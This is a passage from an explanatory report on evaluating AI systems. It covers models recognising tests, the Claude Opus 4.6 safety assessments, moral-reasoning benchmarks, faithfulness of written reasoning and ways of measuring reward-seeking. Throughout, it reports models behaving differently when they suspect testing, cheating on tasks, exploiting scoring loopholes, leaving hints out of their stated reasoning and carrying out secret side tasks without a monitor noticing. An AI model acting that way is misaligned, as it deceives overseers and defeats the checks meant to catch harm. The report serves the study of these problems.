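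Much of this apparent awareness came from recognising the format. Test questions often look like exam questions, so Nayan and colleagues used another 5,733 prompts in which some tests looked like casual chat and some real requests looked like exam questions. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and one model that had scored 0.676 on the conversations fell to 0.508, which is close to guessing. A model that reacts to format can still behave differently in a test, but an evaluator may be able to prevent this by changing how the questions look. Preventing it is harder when the model recognises the purpose of a realistic scenario.

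### Whether suspicion changes what models do

A model may recognise a test and behave no differently. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. This fell to 13.2% when the introduction mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it stressed that the situation was real. The first drop is consistent with models behaving better when watched, but the second was larger, so an evaluator can't conclude from these results that models are simply safer when they think they are in a test.

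Only one of 15 correlations between the study's measures of awareness was statistically significant. A model that is good at spotting tests may change its behaviour less than one that is poor at it. An evaluator therefore can't use a single awareness score to decide how much to discount a safety result.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) looked at what models did when they themselves raised the suspicion that they were being tested. The benchmark has eleven tasks in which a harmless-sounding instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one, a robot has to mix a solution, but the bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which together release chlorine gas. Alt tested six models in six settings, from a written question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. In early versions, models that met a hazard immediately often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two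 ordinary jobs before each hazardous one.

Alt then used a language model to search the visible reasoning for signs that the tested model suspected a test. It found them in 19% of the hazardous episodes in which the tested model gave a single answer, and in 6% of those in which it controlled a robot step by step. Most came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of those in which it didn't. The other two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

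If this pattern holds more widely, tests in simulation make models look safer than they will be in use. But the 15-percentage-point gap may have other causes. Suspicion was more common in the single-answer settings, where the six models combined were also much safer (21% unsafe, against 43% with step-by-step control). An obvious hazard could also make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

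Alt cautions that awareness did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, DeepSeek's reasoning mentioned that this was probably a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct response. It then guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and the model mixed the bleach and acid. Suspicion can therefore make a result worse as well as better, depending on what the model takes the test to reward. (Finding out what a model is after requires other experiments.)

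Visible reasoning is also incomplete evidence. The open-weight models showed all their reasoning, Claude Fable 5.2 gave only summaries, and OpenAI's models mostly showed none. Alt found no sign of suspicion in Fable's summaries, but that doesn't rule it out.

### The assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic gave two early versions to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo's preliminary tests found no serious misbehaviour, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment (whether its aims and behaviour match what its developers intend) without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and said its tests should not count as evidence for or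 against the model's alignment.

Apollo could have reported that it had found no serious misbehaviour, which was true. Readers would probably have taken that as a pass.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model, over three working days. It looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. The model mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when the institute asked it which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, while the earlier models were right 62% and 72% of the time. The new model recognised tests better but mentioned them less often, so an evaluator who counted only the mentions would have concluded that awareness of tests was declining.

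Anthropic tried to find out what the model would do if it were less aware of being tested. Its researchers compared the model's internal activity on pairs of texts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. They took the difference as a pattern associated with being tested and suppressed it while the model worked. They did this with four such patterns, and with unrelated patterns as a control.

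Suppressing one of the four patterns moderately increased bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. The model then behaved badly more often than Opus 4.5, the previous model, normally does, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. In three scenarios that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, bad behaviour stayed near zero. Suppression also made no significant difference to the model's results on two sets of biology questions, so that check found no sign of sandbagging.

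These results are only partly reassuring about blackmail and sabotage. Anthropic could suppress the patterns only weakly, because stronger interference made the model's output degenerate. Researchers using a tool that translates internal activity into text still found frequent signs of test awareness in the blackmail scenario, even when the model no longer mentioned it. The increase in misuse is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the model is less careful with real users than in tests, or that asking "is this a test?" helps it spot suspicious requests. In the second case, the model would ask the same question in real use, and suppressing the pattern removed a useful safeguard.

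METR then reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but thought parts of the argument were weak. Much of the evidence came from artificial scenarios that the model could probably recognise, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how recognising them affected the model's behaviour. METR was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

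METR had also seen misbehaviour that suggested gaps in the assessment. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although the two sets of runs were not strictly comparable. METR accepted the overall conclusion partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer can't have that evidence before release, and it is only weak evidence about harm that would happen in rare circumstances.

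METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. Anthropic's own tests were not fully independent either, because under time pressure it used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that was evaluating the model and to analyse the results. The company considered the risk small for this model but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own assessment in this way.

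Anthropic has since become less confident. Its August 2026 risk report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and the rating stayed at "low" for Claude Fable 5.1. According to the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model has more control over what appears in its written reasoning. It is also better overall at carrying out a secret side task without a monitor noticing, though it did worse than its predecessor on one of the two tests of this. When researchers examined the model's internal activity, they again found that it was aware of being tested without mentioning it.

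The same card lists what Anthropic's automated audit of the model's behaviour leaves out, including very long tasks, work with several agents and tasks that are impossible to complete. It also lists a lack of realism as a weakness of the audit. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Opus that exploited loopholes in how its tasks were scored. That model passed the company's automated alignment tests, and its overall score improved slightly.

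"Low" and "very low" are overall judgements with no measured rate or margin of error, so both count as "indicated" on the four-level scale. The change doesn't mean that anyone measured an increase in harmful behaviour. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5, the model it replaced, on the audit's overall score for misaligned behaviour. The risk estimate can rise even when this score improves, because it also depends on how much harm the model could do and how likely the tests are to reveal misaligned behaviour.

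## Ethical behaviour and moral competence

An evaluator who could watch everything a system does, in tests and in use, would still have to decide whether its behaviour was ethical. NIST warns in its outline that TEVV may never fully address some ethical issues. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) go further in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, arguing that nobody can build a benchmark that measures whether an AI system is ethical.

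### The argument against an ethics benchmark

LaCroix and Luccioni start from the premise that a benchmark needs reference answers. To test ethics, researchers often took their questions from moral dilemmas, which philosophers use to study conflicts between principles. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to divert it to a track where it will kill one. In another version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

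Most people say they would pull the switch but not push the stranger. Many utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on overall welfare, would do both, because five deaths are worse than one. A follower of Kant would at least refuse to push, because pushing treats the stranger merely as a means to an end.

LaCroix and Luccioni point out that philosophers designed moral dilemmas to bring out disagreements. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 while writing about abortion. Her readers had fewer fixed opinions about trolleys than about abortion, so they could think about the principle more easily. Moral dilemmas therefore "have no right answer, by design", and a benchmark that marks one option as correct misuses them.

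An evaluator could instead take the correct answers from public opinion, for example from the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. LaCroix and Luccioni object that a car's score would then measure only its agreement with the people who played. Most players would spare the young, but this shows that a car ought to do so only if we add the moral premise that cars should do what most players prefer.

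LaCroix and Luccioni next draw on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. Moral realists think "murder is wrong" is true or false whatever anyone believes. Error theorists think all such claims are false, because no objective moral values exist. Emotivists think the claims express feelings and are neither true nor false. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that people who build ethics benchmarks take realism for granted, although philosophers still dispute it, and that if realism is wrong, a benchmark has no facts to compare answers with. They don't claim that it is wrong.

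Finally, even if moral facts exist and we know them, test cases would cover only a few of the situations that a system will meet, and a mistake in a rare situation can be very harmful. A healthcare robot in an unfamiliar situation may injure someone, whereas a chess program in an unfamiliar position may only lose the game.

LaCroix and Luccioni therefore want researchers to ask whose values a system meets instead of whether it is ethical. A claim should have the form "model M aligns with values V in context C". The dental practice could say that when two patients want the day's last appointment, its assistant gives the slot to the one in more pain, as the practice's owner decided. A patient who tends to play down pain then knows what to object to. Even a committed utilitarian would have to specify whose values the system meets, because someone has to decide whose welfare counts.

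### Clear cases and reasonable answers

The argument about dilemmas is convincing, but the other two steps don't fully support LaCroix and Luccioni's conclusion. A test needs a standard that its users accept, not objective facts. Teachers mark spelling tests, for example, although correct spelling is only a convention. The point about rare situations applies equally to benchmarks of driving or medical diagnosis. Such situations limit how well a score predicts performance in real use, as with any sample, but they don't make the score meaningless.

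Many moral questions aren't dilemmas. Nobody needs a theory of ethics to see that a dental assistant shouldn't give a patient's address to the patient's violent ex-husband. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) tested models on similarly clear-cut cases, in which a self-driving car could either kill pedestrians or swerve and spare them. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare them about 99% of the time when the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2".

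Such a test can expose a serious defect, but passing it is little evidence of how the system would handle harder cases. The test also fits the form that LaCroix and Luccioni propose. A case is uncontroversial when almost any set of values V gives the same answer, so the evaluator can leave V unstated without misleading anyone.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar offer a way to deal with harder cases in *Beyond Verdicts*. They agree that evaluators generally can't find a single true answer to a moral problem, except in extreme cases, and propose testing whether a system is reasonable. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people in a free society will go on disagreeing about morality and still need to cooperate. On their account, a reasonable agent:

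- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range
- can give adequate reasons for them
- treats morally similar situations alike
- makes only reasonable mistakes.

If two callers want the last appointment, "whoever rang first" and "whoever is in more pain" are both reasonable rules for choosing between them, but "whoever sounds richer" is not. An evaluator can mark the third rule as wrong without ranking the other two or having a final theory of ethics.

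Someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends. A panel of dentists might accept a rule that favours patients who have never missed an appointment, while a panel of patients might reject it. The result depends on the panel, so the evaluator should identify the panel. But people who disagree about the best rule can often agree on which rules are unacceptable, so it is much easier to settle on this standard than on a single right answer. LaCroix and Luccioni's argument therefore refutes the claim that a test has shown a system to be ethical, but it does not rule out narrower tests.

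Researchers have seldom used this approach. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. In 52 of them, the researchers compared the models' judgements with a reference answer, such as the views of crowdworkers or experts. Only 10 assessed whether the judgements were reasonable.

### Errors in the reference answers

Reference answers can also simply be poor. According to *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024), ETHICS is probably the most-cited dataset for testing the ethical abilities of language models. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random prompts from each of three categories in the dataset, which correspond to utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duties) and virtue ethics.

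In the utilitarian questions, a model has to pick the more pleasant of two scenarios, and the two philosophers disagreed with the dataset's answer in 19% of the pairs. They also judged that 17% of the utilitarian questions and 8% of the deontological ones needed more context. Another 18% of the deontological questions didn't test ethics, because a model could answer them just by knowing what is physically impossible.

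These percentages are rough, because with 100 pairs the 19% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The crowdworkers may also have been right about some of the pairs, since philosophers have no special expertise in what is pleasant.

A more serious criticism, which better labels would not answer, is that the categories lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure what their names suggest. The deontological questions test whether a model can apply rules. But some utilitarians also follow rules, which they choose for their good consequences, so applying a rule correctly doesn't distinguish the two theories. The questions about pleasantness cover only hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts nothing but pleasure and pain.

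### Moral performance and moral competence

Suppose the dental practice has chosen its rule, and in ten test calls the assistant gives the last appointment to the patient in more pain every time. The assistant may be responding to the pain, or to the length of the call if patients in pain also talked for longer. In the second case, it would give the slot to a talkative patient with a mild ache over a quieter patient in more pain.

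In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, distinguished moral performance from moral competence. A system shows moral performance when it produces morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence when it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, describes the paper with help from one co-author, the philosopher Joshua May. Haas and colleagues think competence is likely to be the best evidence that a system will perform reliably at scale, which a hospital would need to know before letting it help allocate organs, for instance. They name three obstacles to testing competence.

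One difficulty is that a model may reproduce good moral reasoning without relying on it, because language models have learned from a large part of the internet, including the standard dilemmas and what philosophers wrote about them. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) discuss this "facsimile problem" in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on new cases they can't have seen, designed so that guessing what the evaluator wants to hear leads to a wrong answer.

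Another obstacle is the number of considerations that can matter. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but few people object if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week, however, makes no moral difference. An evaluator can test whether a model distinguishes relevant details from irrelevant ones by varying them one at a time. The dental practice could replay a call with severe pain changed to mild pain, which should affect who gets the slot, and then with a different weekday, which shouldn't. If the assistant's choices change with the pain but not with the other details tested, it is less likely to be relying on an accidental pattern such as call length. The evaluator can't vary every detail, so some doubt remains.

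The third obstacle is moral pluralism, since norms differ between cultures and between fields such as medicine and business. Better test design can't remove this difficulty. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need a global initiative to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

May doesn't believe that current AI systems have moral competence, while Lazar writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. The two views are compatible because Lazar separates recognising and understanding reasons from acting on them, and his research group has mostly studied the former. People can know the right thing to do and not do it, or do it from habit without being able to explain why. High marks for moral analysis are therefore weak evidence of how a system will act.

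Most tests also make the analysis easier than it would be in practice. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work for relying on scenarios that already highlight the morally important facts, for testing whether models predict verdicts instead of examining their reasoning, and for rarely testing whether a model recognises that it needs more information. The survey by Snoswell and colleagues supports this criticism, as they found only one paper that required models to pick out the relevant details from raw information, and only three that tested whether models knew when to find out more. They compare the usual method to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the remaining 1%.

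A typical test script for the dental assistant would state that one patient rang first and another is in severe pain. On a real call, the second patient may spend four minutes on her insurance before mentioning that she hasn't slept for two nights. A good receptionist would notice this and ask why. The supplier could test for this ability by running the assistant on unedited calls and counting how often it asks.

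### Answers that change with the format

A model whose moral judgement changes when only the format of the question changes can't be relying solely on morally relevant considerations. In a paper from April 2025, Oh and Demberg repeated an earlier study that had put Moral Machine questions to language models. The original prompts called the two options "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg relabelled them "(A)" and "(B)", the apparent preferences of Llama 2 7B, a small model, almost entirely reversed. With the new labels, it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, whatever the options contained.

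The earlier study also had a flaw that could make a model appear to have moral preferences it lacked. Its software placed the option that spared pets over humans under "Case 1" about three times as often as under "Case 2", so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to value pets more than people.

Oh and Demberg corrected this and tested four models with 16 versions of each question. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent, but it gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.61% of the dilemmas. It gave the right answer to every version in 64.52% of the clear cases about sparing pedestrians. Some of the changes would probably have happened anyway, because the models' answers were partly random. Some versions were also odd, such as those that listed option B before option A. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that the model could usually follow the instructions and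 that the dilemmas made its answers less consistent.

Those models are now old, but Libert and colleagues found similar problems in nine leading models in September 2026. They put the models in charge of simulated jobs. In one scenario, an agent detects a leak at a chemical plant, but its instructions require it to wait for a legal review before stepping in. Both acting and waiting are defensible, and the model gets no marks for choosing either. Libert and colleagues instead check four conditions:

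- The verdict stays the same when only the wording changes.
- As the harm gets worse, the model may change its verdict at some point but doesn't switch back and forth.
- Repeated runs of the same situation give mostly the same verdict.
- The model doesn't choose an option when everyone affected prefers another and the people in authority permit it.

Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each scenario at five levels of severity, and ran each combination 100 times. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed the rate at which a model chose an action by 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently in all three scenarios, and success in one did not predict success in another.

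The 99 points are the worst result from many comparisons, in dilemmas where a small influence may change the decision. Libert and colleagues conclude that agents based on language models aren't yet the kind of system that can be aligned with anyone's values. Three scenarios can't support such a general claim, since the same models may choose consistently in clearer situations. But the results refute the claim that these models' moral choices are consistent in general.

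Libert and colleagues also stress that consistency is only a minimum. In another of their scenarios, a sales agent talks to a confused elderly customer who has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost. An agent that always recommended the upgrade unless everyone concerned opposed it could meet all four conditions.

### The dispute over MoReBench

An evaluator can avoid the need for a correct verdict by marking the reasoning. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,000 moral scenarios. Each scenario has a rubric, or list of marking criteria, written by one of 53 experts in moral philosophy and reviewed by a second expert. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total. For the last appointment, a rubric might give two points for noting that severe pain can be a sign of infection, and deduct three for advising the receptionist to lie. A language model then checks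 whether an answer meets each criterion. An answer with all the merits and none of the faults scores 100.

Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the reasoning that models produce before their final answer. Across 14 models, this reasoning satisfied 81.1% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those on weighing considerations against each other. For many commercial models, they could see only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out points the model had considered.

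Zhu and Lazar (2026) challenged this conclusion in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* because the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. The philosophers had listed what a good analysis should contain, while the models had written an analysis, which normally leaves some points out. In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar reported results for models that wrote rubrics for 100 of the same cases. The table gives results for five of the seven models, as percentages of the human rubric.

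| Model | Covered by the model's own rubric | Score for its open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The leading models could evidently name many considerations that they had left out of their open answers. A low score therefore reflected the task as well as their ability, which is another example of the elicitation problem.

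However, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its open answers were much worse. Perhaps small models can list most of the relevant considerations but can't organise them into an argument. Or perhaps any long list of sensible points, such as "considers everyone affected", will match most of what a philosopher writes. An evaluator could check by comparing each model's rubric with the human rubric for an unrelated case, where a high match would mean that the measure is too lenient.

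Zhu and Lazar also found that, in 100 cases chosen to favour the humans, the models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the human ones. But nearly two-thirds of the surplus concerned practical wisdom or the framing of the analysis, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of these points may not count as moral considerations.

They then examined the wording of the human criteria. Many combined several demands, such as mentioning a consideration and explaining how it affects the conclusion. MoReBench's instructions required criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public cases against this rule and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The two models changed 44% of the criteria. After these changes, the average score of 13 models rose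 from 70.9 to 89.3.

The best and worst models were only 11.7 points apart before the change, so the wording of the criteria affected the scores more than the choice of model did. A reader therefore can't take a score of 70% as a measure of how well a model reasons about ethics.

The 89% figure isn't necessarily the better measure. More general criteria are easier to meet, so scores were bound to rise. Under MoReBench's instructions, the philosophers also had to make each criterion specific to the dilemma, which conflicts somewhat with making it general. With the rewritten criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the original criteria hadn't separated these two models well either.

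Chiu and colleagues checked their original rubrics on answers that experts had deliberately written at low, medium and high quality, and the scores differed significantly between the three levels. Repeating this check with the new criteria would show whether they still distinguish good reasoning from bad. It would also bring people back into the process, which matters because language models rewrote the criteria, reviewed the changes and marked the answers, and they might all miss the same errors.

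The same check provides a rough human comparison. Two groups of experts wrote high-quality answers to 30 cases, arguing for opposite conclusions. Their answers scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, which suggests that the rubrics don't favour one conclusion. The paper's formula gives scores from −1 to 1, but its text describes a scale from 0 to 100, so it is unclear how these figures compare with the models' scores. On either scale, good human answers scored far below the maximum, so a model's failure to reach it isn't evidence of weak moral reasoning.

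The best-supported finding is that leading models can list most of the considerations philosophers do when given a description of the case and asked for a list. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do this and still miss what matters in a messier situation. They also acknowledge that their results don't show whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons, and that rubrics can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the preceding argument.

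### What an evaluator can report

The dental practice can still learn a good deal about its assistant's conduct by asking narrower questions. For each question, the table gives the strongest result that current methods can support, on the four-level scale.

| Question about the assistant | How to test it | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|
| Does it obey a stated rule, such as giving the last slot to the patient in most pain? | Count violations in a sample of calls with known pain levels | Estimated, or proved if separate software can enforce the rule |
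| Does it decide the same way when only the wording changes? | Replay each call in several versions | Estimated, for the kinds of change tested |
| Do its decisions fall within a range that a named panel accepts? | Have the panel mark a sample of decisions | Estimated, as agreement with that panel |
| Does it notice the relevant considerations? | Use unedited calls with important details mentioned in passing | Indicated |
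| Does it decide on the basis of those considerations? | Vary relevant and irrelevant details one at a time | Indicated |
| Is it ethical? | No agreed standard for marking the answers | Not assessed |

An evaluator can calculate a margin of error for the share of planted details that the assistant notices. But the result counts only as "indicated" for how well it notices details in general, because someone chose the planted ones, and real patients will mention things nobody thought to include.

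Obeying a rule is the easiest of these to test, but testing obedience doesn't show whether the rule is good. If the owner told the assistant to favour patients with expensive treatment plans, it could do so in all 500 test calls and get a perfect score. The supplier can report that score, with its margin, and name the person who chose the rule, but the practice has to defend the rule to its patients.

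## Explanations, motives, understanding and experience

Suppose a patient asks the dental practice's AI assistant why another caller got the last appointment, and it answers that the other caller was in more pain. The practice may want to know whether this explanation is true, what the assistant was trying to achieve when it chose, whether it understands what pain means, and whether it has feelings. All four questions concern something inside the system, so evaluators have to infer the answers from its behavior or the numbers it computes internally. They have much better evidence about explanations than about feelings.

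### Clear explanations and true explanations

An evaluator can measure how clear an explanation is by testing its readers. The practice could show the assistant's explanation to 100 patients, describe new pairs of callers, and ask which caller in each pair should get the slot according to the explanation. The share of correct answers estimates, with a margin of error, how well patients understand the explanation.

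A clear explanation may still be false. Suppose an assistant says it favoured one patient because "he was in more pain", when in fact it favours whoever talks for longest. Patients will understand the explanation and be misled by it. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output, and patients can't judge that by reading it.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a model can write sensible reasoning for an answer it reached in another way. To test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, researchers change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and rewording it. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is missing, the model probably didn't need that half. An unchanged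 answer is harder to interpret when a mistake has been inserted, because a model that relies on its reasoning may correct the mistake.

Researchers can also add a hint to the question, such as a note that an expert prefers answer C. If a model picks C with the hint and something else without it, the hint influenced the answer, and faithful reasoning would mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments by Chen and colleagues on models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that a scoring process rates highly. These models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time, so someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

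*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put the hint into the model's own reasoning, and the model continues as if it had written the hint itself. For the dental assistant, the hint might be a reason to leave painkillers out of its advice on toothache. If the advice normally includes painkillers but omits them after the insertion, the inserted text caused the omission, because the question hasn't changed. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning changed the models' answers, but the models did not disclose this when the researchers asked about those answers.

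A model can also mention a hint without using it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests whether a model uses a hint by altering the hint and checking whether the answer changes with it. The paper uses arithmetic problems with hints. During training, 75% of the hints were correct, so a model could score about 75% by copying every hint. Changes to the training method made the reasoning more faithful on this task, which suggests that developers can improve faithfulness as well as measure it.

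A stricter test predicts one particular wrong answer. Suppose a model is working out 3 × 4 + 5 and writes 12 as the intermediate result. Researchers alter the model's internal numbers so that they represent 13 instead. If the model uses that step, it should now answer 18. Any other wrong answer would be weaker evidence, since almost any damage to a model can cause mistakes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies both this test and the standard test of faithfulness to the same questions to measure how much the two disagree.

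Such experiments can estimate how often reasoning is faithful for one kind of question and one kind of interference, but they provide less evidence about any single explanation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that a task's difficulty affects how much the written reasoning contributes to the answer, perhaps because a model can do an easy sum without writing anything down. Reasoning can also be accurate but omit the factor that mattered most. *Lie to Me* discusses this as a separate problem. On the four-level scale, "he was in more pain" is therefore at best indicated as the true reason for the assistant's choice.

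### Separating two motives

A faithful explanation covers one decision, but evaluators often want to know what a model is trying to achieve in general. During training, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. A model that aims to satisfy the grader and a model that aims to do what its developers intend will behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated these motives by teaching models that the grader and other people want different things. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite style. For the other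 copy, they swapped the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is how often the code has style $f$. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the developer $D$ prefers the opposite. In the second term, their preferences are reversed. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it follows the developer's.

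Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives an example in which GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and submitted the code that users were said to prefer.

The design also needs two parties whose preferences conflict. In early experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and the method failed. For example, the researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents about a fictional EU law that required a certain style of code, the model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and it adopted the style. This would have made it look as if the model were trying to obey the EU.

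The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that was meant to increase its abilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

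| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the 9% condition, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The late version therefore mostly kept its promise against the leadership's supposed wishes, so its honesty there is not evidence that it valued honesty.

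The gaps changed comparatively little between versions when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against EU law. This counts against the alternative explanation that later versions just absorb the documents better, because those gaps should then have grown too. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models with known motives. It mostly identified whom each model had learned to please, although a model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for a model that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

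The experiment gives good evidence that what these versions of o3 had learned about the grader affected their behaviour, and that this effect grew during one training run. It doesn't show why they followed the grader. A model might treat the grader's approval as a goal in itself, or seek it to avoid retraining that would change some other goal, and either motive would produce the same gap. The difference matters because a model trying to avoid retraining might stop behaving well once graders could no longer affect it.

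The method also compares only the parties the researchers chose, and something they left out may influence the model more. A gap of zero may mean that the documents didn't work. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and the extra training could have changed the models in ways nobody checked. The researchers also doubt that the method will keep working on models that can recognise an implanted belief. The size of the gap counts as "estimated" on the four-level scale, but the motive behind it is only "indicated". A buyer such as the dental practice usually can't run this test, because it requires retraining copies of the model.

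### Reading a model's internal activity

If evaluators could read a model's internal activity directly, they would depend less on behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how models work internally. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has moved towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now uses tools that do this in monitoring its models. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change of direction by Google DeepMind's team.

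These tools are becoming more necessary because written reasoning is less informative than it used to be. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the translation tools. One language model turns internal numbers into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, which favors descriptions that contain information about the original numbers. The tool helped to reveal Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken awareness of tests, a finding that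 other methods supported.

However, the training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true. Suppose the numbers represent a caller in severe pain, and the description reads "a woman in her forties in severe pain". The second model can learn to ignore the invented sex and age and still reconstruct the numbers well, so the training does little to remove these details. An evaluator needs a separate check to tell which parts of the description are real.

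Intervention provides such a check. Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic found a pattern in Claude Fable 5's internal activity that was associated with graders, then counteracted that pattern during training tasks. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the pattern was affecting what the model did. This is stronger evidence than a description alone, but researchers can get it only for patterns they have already found and named.

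### Whether a system understands

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes behavioural properties from cognitive ones. Behavioural properties, such as safety, security and speed, can be defined by a system's inputs and outputs. Cognitive properties, such as understanding, rationality and honesty, concern what the system knows and how it reasons. Sifakis argues that behaviour alone generally can't establish that a system has cognitive properties.

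He gives a formula for dishonesty. An agent $x$ is dishonest if it asserts a claim $p$ that it knows to be false:

$$\text{says}(x, p) \land \text{knows}(x, \neg p)$$

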